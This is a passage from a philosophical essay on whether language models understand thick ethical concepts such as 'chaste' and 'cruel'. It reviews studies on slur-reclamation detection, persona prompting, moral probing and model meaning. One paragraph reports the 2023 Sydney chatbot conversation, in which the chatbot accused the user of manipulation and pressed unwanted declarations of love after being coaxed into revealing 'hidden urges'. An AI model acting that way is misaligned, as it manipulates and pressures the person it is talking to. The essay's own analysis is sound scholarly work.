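Chance and her colleagues compared these judgements with scores from Perspective API, an older program that many platforms used to score posts for abuse. For posts containing the slur for Black people, the program's score differed on average by 0.14 from the share of judges who would report the post if an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if an insider had. In effect, the program scored every post as if an outsider had written it. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes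 at once, because a British slang word for cigarettes is spelled like the slur for gay men.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems on the same posts. Four were general language models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. Each had to sort the posts into reclaimed and derogatory uses. Agreement with the majority of the judges ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the slur for Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best scored 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to their instructions. WildGuard, a moderation system, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

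Five of the systems also gave reasons. Without definitions, they explained reclaimed uses of the insult aimed at women with words like "affectionately" and "playful". When the prompt included definitions that described reclamation in terms of pride, camaraderie and identity, their reasons for all three words used those terms instead. Words from the prompt's account of reclamation appeared even in reasons for calling a post derogatory. If a system repeats the supplied definition whatever its verdict, its explanation is weak evidence that it understands the point of reclamation.

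Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail Black users worst. They may be right, but these posts are a poor test of that. Even when the judges of the slur for Black people only had to agree on whether it was reclaimed, their alpha was −0.025, no better than chance. A majority vote among people who agree so little is a poor standard for testing a model's predictions. The judges also answered this question on the supposition that the author was an insider, which was not part of the models' task as Chance and Chang describe it. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is also well behind current models.

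A larger experiment gives similar evidence about agreement. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 19 teams built programs to detect reclaimed slurs in 4,983 posts related to LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers, only some of them LGBTQ+, judged each post. The programs' scores run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to reclaimed and other uses. The organizers trained a small language model as a baseline.

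| Language of the posts | Agreement among the judges (alpha) | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The programs did best where the judges agreed most, as one would expect if they were tracking the judges. But they could also have classified some of the Italian posts by particular words or spellings. Some altered spellings of one slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while only 5 of the 456 posts that the organizers counted under "trans" were reclaimed. The organizers had also searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that programs may rely on cues like these. Victor could have learned such cues quickly without asking what the people who wrote the posts meant.

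The majority's verdict was also a doubtful guide to how insiders use slurs. The English speakers counted one post as reclaimed use. Its author said they used a slur for trans people only when talking about repairing cars, and that trans people were too fabulous for the abbreviation. The remark is friendly, but the author is declining to use the word for people, not reclaiming it with pride.

For Italian and Spanish, the teams could also use the post author's short biography, but more than half of the programs did worse with it, and none improved by much more than 0.03. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a program that first estimated how likely the author was to be LGBTQ+ and then judged the post. It scored below the baseline in Italian and just below it in Spanish. Many biographies contained only things like "Music lover", so a human judge might not have learned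 much from them either.

Most teams trained small models for the task. A large language model won only in English, where the winning team gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a database of reclaimed terms. In the competition, models tracked native speakers' verdicts to some extent, at least in Italian, but they showed little ability to tell who may use a word and none to explain why the word matters.

### Answering as somebody else

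An observer also has to report an outlook without taking it on. Researchers have often approached this by telling a model to answer as a member of some group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared GPT-4's answers with what members of the group wrote and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. For many groups, GPT-4's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations. The study's explanation is that text mentioning a person's identity is often written about people with that identity rather than by them, since white people, for example, rarely mention being white.

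*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found similar problems in five models. When the models described themselves as non-binary, Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, their answers were less varied and relied more on a few recurring words. They also used languages other than English in up to 10.5 per cent of their answers as Hispanic people, and in at most 0.8 per cent for any other racial or ethnic group. In an older experiment, *I Am Not Them* (2024), a model given an individualist role agreed somewhat more with individualist statements, but its agreement with collectivist ones fell by much more. These results show that a model can take up a role but often plays it as an outsider would. They are evidence against explanation of the point, though GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now old.

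Models also have moral leanings when nobody gives them a role. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a wide range of models a psychological survey based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. Yet GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 predict American norms extremely well. So a model may get better at predicting a community's verdicts while the verdicts it gives without a role move away from them. Ruth, similarly, learned the town's words without her verdicts moving closer to the town's.

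That comparison is loose, because the two studies asked different questions. To test directly whether a model goes from reporting a community's verdicts to endorsing them, researchers would ask it about the same case twice, once for the townspeople's verdict and once for a verdict with no community named. They would then check whether either answer moves closer to the other as the conversation goes on. None of these four studies ran such a test.

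### Looking inside a model

Another approach is to look for moral distinctions in a model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three small open models trained only to predict text. For each of six concerns in moral foundations theory, the study used 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, grammar and subject. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe for each concern, a simple classifier that learns to use the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Each probe picks out a direction in that activity.

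The average similarity between the six directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The models were therefore doing more than registering that something moral was at issue, but they did not have six separate detectors. Reblitz-Richardson also tried dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two conflicting concerns, here care and authority, but that combination accounted for less than half of it.

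Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but the test could hardly have found any, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

Probing of this kind makes it harder to hold that a model registers only a general tone of disapproval, but it doesn't test either tracking or explanation of the point. A probe shows that a classifier can find a distinction in the model's activity, not that the model uses the distinction when it judges a case. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part of the six directions might reflect strong emotion rather than morality. The six concerns are also a psychologist's (etic) categories. "Sanctity" would group the nun's vow with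 a rule about unclean food, though the townspeople might see no connection.

### Good answers and good reasons

In "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They also describe a "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains as the problem that a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning without anything stable behind it.

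Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, explained its proposals to his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026). The standard moral test questions and commentary on them appear in models' training data, so researchers need new questions. In one of the roadmap's examples, artificial insemination makes a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. A model might condemn this for the wrong reason, namely its resemblance to incest. The roadmap also proposes varying the wording and format of questions, and changing one fact at a time. For example, a model's judgement of a man's lie to his wife should change if he is planning a surprise party, but not if he tells the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

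These tests come close to separating Ruth from Victor. In the widow's case, one could change a relevant detail, such as whether the neighbour's wife knew about the letters, and then an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the ink. But competence in the roadmap's sense means responding to what really is morally relevant, whereas Ruth responds to what the townspeople *think* is relevant. Because morality varies between cultures, the roadmap suggests a global effort to build tests for particular ones. It also counts as a difficulty the fact that models can answer from several incompatible outlooks without a stable one of their own, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. That flexibility would be partly an advantage for someone whose job is to report other people's outlooks.

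Others had already complained that researchers mostly check verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviews this problem, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes five things to test instead, including whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, and recognises when it needs more information. Testing that last ability would be especially useful here, since Ruth showed her understanding partly by knowing what to ask about the widow's visits.

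*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant noise to scenarios changed the number of morally relevant features that all eight tested models listed, but left the substance of those features much the same. This is an encouraging step towards explanation, because a model that lists the right features has at least found what a reason could refer to. But the method deliberately does without human judgements for comparison, so it can't show whether a model has listed the features a particular community cares about or is consistently wrong about a concept such as chastity.

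### A test without the words

Every model in these experiments had learned from text in which people use words like "cruel", argue about them and say why they matter. So even the excellent predictions of American norms don't show whether an outsider could learn a thick concept from neutral facts alone, as Hare believed and McDowell denied. None of the experiments included the most direct test, which would be to train a model on text without "cruel", its synonyms and its translations. Researchers would then show the model neutral descriptions of acts, each with the villagers' yes or no, and ask it about new cases that villagers had judged separately.

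Training a model on text that excludes a concept such as cruelty would be feasible on a small scale. One team in the MultiPRIDE competition trained a small model from scratch on limited text, and it still scored 0.84 on the Italian posts. Deciding what to remove would be harder. A corpus without the word "cruel" would still contain "heartless", "poor thing", and stories in which a bystander snatches the whip from the carter. Removing all of that might leave little human writing. The descriptions given to the model are also a problem, because whoever writes them has to choose which facts to mention. A writer who notes that the youths despised the old man they made dance has already shown the model which fact matters.

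The test would also need human scores for comparison. Villagers should predict one another's verdicts, so that nobody blames a model for missing a consensus that doesn't exist. Outsiders who had lived in the village could judge the same cases, as could a second model with its vocabulary intact. The cases should include pairs that a crude rule would get wrong, such as the youths' joke and the grandchildren's paper hat.

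An easier version would teach an existing model an unfamiliar word from labelled examples, perhaps a word from a language with little written text. But the model would already know "taboo", "shame" and thousands of other evaluative words, as Kirchin's anthropologist did when she worked out SCHMABOO. Its success would support the claim that an outsider can reach a new concept from concerns she already knows, but it would not test Hare's claim.

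If the model without the vocabulary failed, Hare could say that it had seen too few cases. If it predicted the villagers' judgements as well as they predict one another's, McDowell's followers could still say that it would fail on later cases, but they would be claiming that success is impossible in principle without any observed failure to support the claim.

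## Is a language model like the ethnographer, the native speaker or neither?

Suppose the people of Ruth's town have kept a century of letters, sermons, newspapers and school-board minutes, and an engineer includes them in a language model's training data. The model becomes very good at predicting whom the townspeople will call chaste. The townswoman can do this too, because she grew up with the word, and so can Ruth, who learned it as an adult without sharing the values behind it.

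| | Townswoman | Ruth | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did she or it learn the word? | By hearing it as a child | By hearing it as an adult, and by asking | By predicting the next word in text |
| Earlier ethical vocabulary | None | The one she grew up with | None |
| Who corrects mistakes? | Family and neighbours | The townspeople | The text, then raters who mostly live elsewhere |
| Does chastity give her or it reasons to act? | Yes | Not in her own life | Philosophers disagree |
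| Can she or it refuse the word in a voice of her or its own? | Yes, as Nora refused "lewd" | Yes | Philosophers disagree |

### The model as ethnographer

Like Ruth, the model can report an outlook without sharing it. It can tell a user what the townspeople would think of the widow's letters and what people in Cairo or Kyoto might think. Nobody supposes that it holds all these opinions. It can also advise Clara from the town's point of view, as Ruth did. Williams's observer is flexible in the same way, but he also has a standpoint of his own.

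Ruth needed her earlier experience to learn the word. She understood why the letters counted as unfaithful because she had kept a promise not to read her father's diaries. Similarly, Kirchin's anthropologist worked out SCHMABOO from concepts she already had. The model had no such starting point, because it learned "chaste", "betrayal" and "taboo" together from the same text.

This matters less once training is over. If the townspeople coin a new ethical word next year, the model can approach it through thousands of words it already has, much as the anthropologist did. It has also read about many promises to the dead, whereas Ruth had only one to go on, and that one misled her about the wife whose husband allowed her to take a lover. Ruth found out because the townspeople told her, but they may never correct the model.

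Deana Kotiga, a researcher who used language models in her work at the polling firm Ipsos, thinks they make bad ethnographers for a different reason. In a 2026 guest post on a University of Surrey blog, she writes that an ethnographer must tolerate silence. She counts to ten when someone finishes a sentence, because the real answer often comes after the prepared one. A model produces a plausible continuation immediately. She also finds that models finish half-formed ideas too early, although ethnographers learn most when something doesn't fit what they thought they knew. Kotiga says she drafted parts of the post with a model's help.

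She is probably right about fieldwork, at least with today's chatbots. But Benedict never sat in silence in a Japanese house, and she still learned enough about *on* to teach Japanese readers something. She looked for whatever baffled her and asked someone about it. During training, a surprising word changes a model's parameters more than an expected one, which is a little like being baffled, but the model can't then ask the author what he meant.

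### Thick description by machine

Some researchers want models to do part of the ethnographer's writing, whether or not the models understand what they write. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) point out that large institutions mostly take in numbers. A music service records how often someone plays a song, but not whether she plays it at work or with friends. National income figures don't distinguish buying a house from choosing a home. They contrast these numbers with Malinowski's account of the Kula, an exchange in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The voyages made sense only once he had explained what the objects meant to the islanders. Descriptions like his used to require a trained person, so nobody could produce them by the million. Kommers and colleagues think models now can, at least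 in part, and that hospitals, schools and governments could use the results alongside their statistics.

"Thin" has acquired a third meaning here, after Ryle's and Williams's. For Kommers and colleagues, a thin description is typically a number.

Kommers and colleagues say explicitly that they are not asking whether a model understands what it writes. That may be reasonable for a hospital, where patients can object to a bad description of themselves. But a description can be rich and still be wrong. A model that had never read about the trade pact in Morocco could write a vivid account of Cohen as a spy, including his motives, and the French officers would have found it convincing. One challenge they list is combining lived experience with critical distance. For Ruth's town, this would mean finding readers who know the place well enough to notice when a fluent description is false.

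*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses "thick" in a more formal sense, for proposed models of value that have a structure like a grammar and would leave people free to disagree about the content. One requirement is that a system learning norms from what people do must not mistake trends for norms. Suppose the town's records show that widows wear grey and don't write to married men. Counting what widows do would not reveal that only the second is a norm. But people reproach a widow who writes to a married man, and at most tease one who wears a red hat. Since reproaches often end up in letters and sermons, a model could learn this difference from text.

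### The model as native speaker

The townswoman learned "chaste" by hearing people use it until she could use it too, and she never translated it into anything else. MacIntyre thought outsiders should learn a rival tradition's language this way. In one respect a model comes closer to doing so than most outsiders, since it learns by exposure, without being given a dictionary. It also gets thousands of times as much exposure as a young child. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, by the computer scientist Jared Moore (2022), cites an estimate that an American child hears between ten and fifty million words by the age of five. GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 0.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

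A child does more than hear the word "cruel", though. When she pulls the cat's tail, her mother says "Don't, that's cruel" and takes the cat away. The child learns what counts as cruel and that people expect her to care whether she is being cruel.

Training corrects a model differently from the way adults correct a child. If a character in a novel calls the bonesetter cruel for setting the girl's arm, training on that passage makes the model more likely to predict "cruel" in similar passages. The girl's mother would tell the character that he was mistaken. The model has to learn to predict what both of them would say, so from the beginning it learns the word more as an observer does than as a child does.

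Raters come closer to the mother's role, because they treat some answers as better than others. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) report a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that such feedback is what connects a model's words to the world, since it holds the model to a standard. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this because models seem to produce meaningful text without any feedback. Even if the proposal is right, the standard will rarely be the town's, since a rater who finds chastity quaint will correct the model towards her own use of the word.

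Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, treat a language model as an insider, but as a small copy of a whole society, including its disagreements, rather than a single member. When a child shouts "That's unfair!", she draws on much that her society connects with fairness, and a model trained on enough of that society's writing has learned those connections too. On this view, engineers who adjust a model to a few chosen values mostly remove the moral outlooks it already had that differ from their own.

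But nobody belongs to a society in this way. When the preacher argues that a neglectful husband is unchaste, the townspeople take sides. Pock and colleagues accept that a model doesn't settle on one context as people do, and they think this lets it know the society better than any single member could. That would make it an exceptionally well-informed observer. They also concede that the data largely omit communities with mainly oral traditions, so the model is not a good observer of every community.

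### Acting on the word

The townswoman leaves some letters unanswered because answering them would be unchaste. Models now send letters and do other tasks for people, so one can ask whether the concept "unchaste" could ever give a model a reason to act.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that models already have considerable normative competence, meaning the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. They can apply general commitments to particular situations, and they can govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents that go far beyond lists of permitted and forbidden acts. It may be hard to tell whether a system is really acting from a given reason, but *Artificial Persons* replies that if we can find out when it isn't, we can presumably find out when it is.

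*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the opposing view that systems built on optimization can't respond to norms at all. To do so, a system would have to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and suspend its work when it lacked good grounds for continuing. A lawyer who cites a case without checking it has violated a norm and not merely made an error, because asserting something requires evidence, not just plausibility.

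This requirement seems too demanding for thick concepts. Williams held only that they give reasons, which other reasons may outweigh. Clara could decide to answer her old admirer because he is dying, and still understand "unchaste" as well as anyone in the town. So weighing chastity against other things doesn't prevent a system from mastering the concept.

It matters more whether the model acts on its own reasons or the user's. If Clara asks a model to handle her letters as a respectable woman of the town would, and it advises against a warm reply, it is acting on her reasons, as a lawyer does for a client. If it gave the same advice to a woman in another city who had never mentioned chastity, it would be behaving like the townswoman. Today's models probably wouldn't do that with "chaste", but they often object unasked when someone plans to do something cruel. So a model may be closer to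 the native speaker with "cruel" and to the ethnographer with "chaste". Ruth is in the same position, since she uses "cruel" in earnest and "chaste" only from the town's point of view.

### Roles

Nora can say that "lewd" isn't a word of hers. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but on the role-play account this is only a line that suits its character. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who helped popularize the account in 2023, gave the example of a guessing game in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player reruns the last step, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, which suggests that it never settled on one. Perhaps a second run of the chatbot's conversation about "lewd" would likewise produce a character who uses the word in earnest.

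In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with a Microsoft chatbot code-named Sydney. He kept telling it that they were friends and that it could safely discuss its hidden urges. It described some frightening ones, then accused him of being manipulative, and he apologized. Later it declared its love for him and wouldn't drop the subject, and he accused *it* of being manipulative. "Manipulative" is a thick word, and both accusations seem to fit.

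*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) studies this exchange without assuming anything about inner states. It credits the chatbot with communicative competence, the anthropologist Dell Hymes's term for the ability to communicate in ways that suit a culture and an occasion. For example, when the chatbot refused to reveal its code name, it apologized and gave a reason, as polite speakers do.

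A role player can evidently apply a thick word well enough to get an apology. Defenders of the role-play account can accept this, since an actor playing Menelaus can rightly call Paris treacherous. Williams's ethnographer also pretends to identify with the insiders, but when she stops pretending she has her own life to go back to. The best reply on the model's behalf is that training with feedback gives it something similar to that life, a usual character that appears in nearly every conversation and has fairly steady views about which words are demeaning.

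That engineers gave the model that character isn't much of an objection, since Nora's mother gave Nora hers. Nora then changed it at nineteen, after thinking about what her mother condemned. A model can also play someone else when asked without this counting against it, just as Ruth can play a townswoman for an evening. But it would count against the model if a user could get it to use "lewd" in earnest by repeating the request often enough, without offering any reason.

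### The library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea under the name "bibliotechnism". A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original. A new sentence can also get its meaning from existing text. Suppose a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the form of a sentence that a person wrote. If a program that drew single words at random happened to produce the same sentence, the sentence would be meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models resemble the name-swapping program, because they turn intelligible text into more intelligible text.

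On this account, a model that writes that the widow was unchaste is repeating the townspeople's reproach without condemning her itself, just as a library doesn't condemn her by keeping their letters.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it gets its reference from the intentions of the raters, the developers, the user or the reader. If a program had assembled the request at random, for instance, no user would have intended anything, but the name would still seem to refer to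 Robespierre.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name for him. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should take such cases as evidence that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have established the view.

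A thick word could raise the same problem. Someone might ask a model to invent a word for people who give presents in order to be thanked, and then ask whether it fits an uncle who gives anonymously but leaves the receipt on the hall table. No text contains the new word, so the model can't be repeating anyone's verdict about the uncle, though it may still be combining what people have written about vanity and gifts. If it also judged further cases well, "library" would be a poor description of it. It might be more like a librarian who has understood the books, but a librarian could understand the word without disapproving of the uncle.

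### Borrowed words

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen compare language models with speakers who take their words from a community. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, though Gödel proved it. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she still says something false about him, because she got the name from people who used it to refer to him. Models also got their words from people who used them meaningfully. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "chaste" can mean in a model's answer what it means in the town.

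Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowing a word takes an intention to borrow it. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it with the same reference. They also think speakers need more specific intentions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking. Since they think models lack such intentions, they conclude that nothing a model produces has a literal meaning.

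One of their reasons is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" identically whether the word refers to the animal or to sports equipment. This is true at the first step, but the model then recomputes the encoding using the surrounding words, so "bat" is encoded differently in a passage about caves than in one about cricket.

Their point about borrowing is harder to answer for "chaste", which the townspeople and Ruth's friends at home spell the same way. Ruth makes clear whose word she is borrowing by saying "what they call chaste". A model that has read both groups' writing has no particular community to defer to unless the conversation indicates one.

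Deference also explains too little, because a theory of what the model's words mean doesn't explain how the model in the example knows, or at least predicts, which widow the town will condemn next. Lucy can refer to Peano even though the only thing she believes about him is false. Similarly, someone who had merely borrowed "chaste" from the town could use it with the town's meaning and have no idea whom people would condemn next.

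### If a model tracks "cruel", was McDowell wrong?

McDowell's case against splitting "cruel" into a neutral description and an evaluation depends on his claim that nobody could master the word without trying to make sense of what insiders care about. Suppose a language model predicts insiders' use of "cruel" as well as they predict one another's and, as many people believe, cares about nothing. Hare's followers could say that it has mastered the word in a way McDowell considered impossible.

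*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lends them some support. It holds that spelling out thick concepts such as generosity for a machine naturally requires assuming that their descriptive and evaluative components can be separated. A machine that used "cruel" correctly might then seem to confirm this assumption.

A program can produce the right verdicts about cruelty without containing a neutral description of what cruel acts have in common. A neuroscientist could in principle explain in neutral terms how a villager's brain leads her to say "cruel", and McDowell has no reason to deny it. That explanation would describe the villager, not what cruel acts have in common, and a description of the model's parameters would likewise describe only the model. Hare could reply that he needed only a rule, not a short or illuminating description, and that the parameters amount to a very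 long rule for getting from the neutral facts of a case to a verdict.

That would be a good reply if the model had learned from neutral facts, but it learned from text already sorted by insiders' evaluations. The sorting alone can't disqualify the model, because Victor had the villagers' verdicts too, but he never had their explanations of what upset them. A model that has read those explanations relies on insiders' evaluations, much as Blackburn said people can when they judge who is pig-headed, so its success doesn't show that Hare was right.

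Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) gives a reason to think that models will depend on such help more in ethics than elsewhere. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a model could fill gaps in its data by inference. Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single x. If we know that the x is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. Queloz argues that ethical truths largely don't fit together like this, so models will find it harder to work out the missing ones. For example, nothing we know about the nun or the faithful wife implies that it is unchaste to leave a married man a book of love poems with one page turned down.

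A model that predicts verdicts needs ordinary facts about what people will say, not ethical truths. But what they will say sometimes depends on a decision about "chaste" that they haven't made yet, and a model, like Ruth, can only try to predict that decision. Queloz thinks human agency has to play a larger part in practical thought for this sort of reason.

The model's supposed success is more awkward for the view that Williams heard from Foot and Murdoch, at least on the strict reading, which requires a learner to share the insiders' evaluations. If the model has no concerns, it has learned the word without sharing those evaluations. Someone who holds the strict view would have to say that the model does care about cruelty, or that it will misapply the word in untested cases.

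Williams asked only that an observer grasp the concept's point in imagination, so he and McDowell could both say that the model succeeds because something in it works as a grasp of the point. Jared Moore explains why right answers alone aren't enough. An enormous table that listed a sensible reply to every possible remark would be perfectly reliable, but he wouldn't say it understood, just as he wouldn't say that a person who blurts out the correct answer without thinking understands. He looks instead for internal representations similar enough to a human speaker's.

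There is some evidence that language models represent different moral concerns separately. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these representations form while models are learning to predict text, and that pushing a model's internal activity in the direction of one concern reliably shifts its moral answers. This shows that the answers depend on these directions, which a probe alone could not establish. But something can affect a model's answers without being a reason for them, just as a drug can make a man more forgiving without being one of his reasons for forgiving anybody. A model could also represent such broad concerns without representing what the townspeople see in the widow's letters.

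Representing a concern is also different from having it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act, and Ruth's case shows why this separation is useful for thick concepts. She has a good picture of what the townspeople care about but no disposition to live by it. A model might have such a picture and no concerns of its own to set aside. Williams never considered an observer like that, but his requirement doesn't clearly exclude it.

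This defence risks becoming empty. If we credit any successful predictor with a grasp of the point simply because it succeeds, no success could count against McDowell. His followers therefore need a test for that grasp that is separate from the verdicts the model learned to predict. Ruth passed such a test when she heard that the widow had visited her neighbour and knew to ask whether he was ill.

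Another test would change what the insiders care about without changing the recorded verdicts. The townspeople say that a husband can't release his wife from her vow because she made it to God as well. One could ask the model what they would say about the wife and her lover if the whole town lost its faith but still cared just as much about keeping promises. Ruth would expect many of them to say that the husband can now release her, and that he has. Victor's list would give him no reason to expect any change. If the model predicted this change and others like it, its success would not support Hare's view. If it could only repeat the old verdicts, yet still matched the villagers on every ordinary case of cruelty, McDowell's followers would have to explain how it did so without grasping the point.
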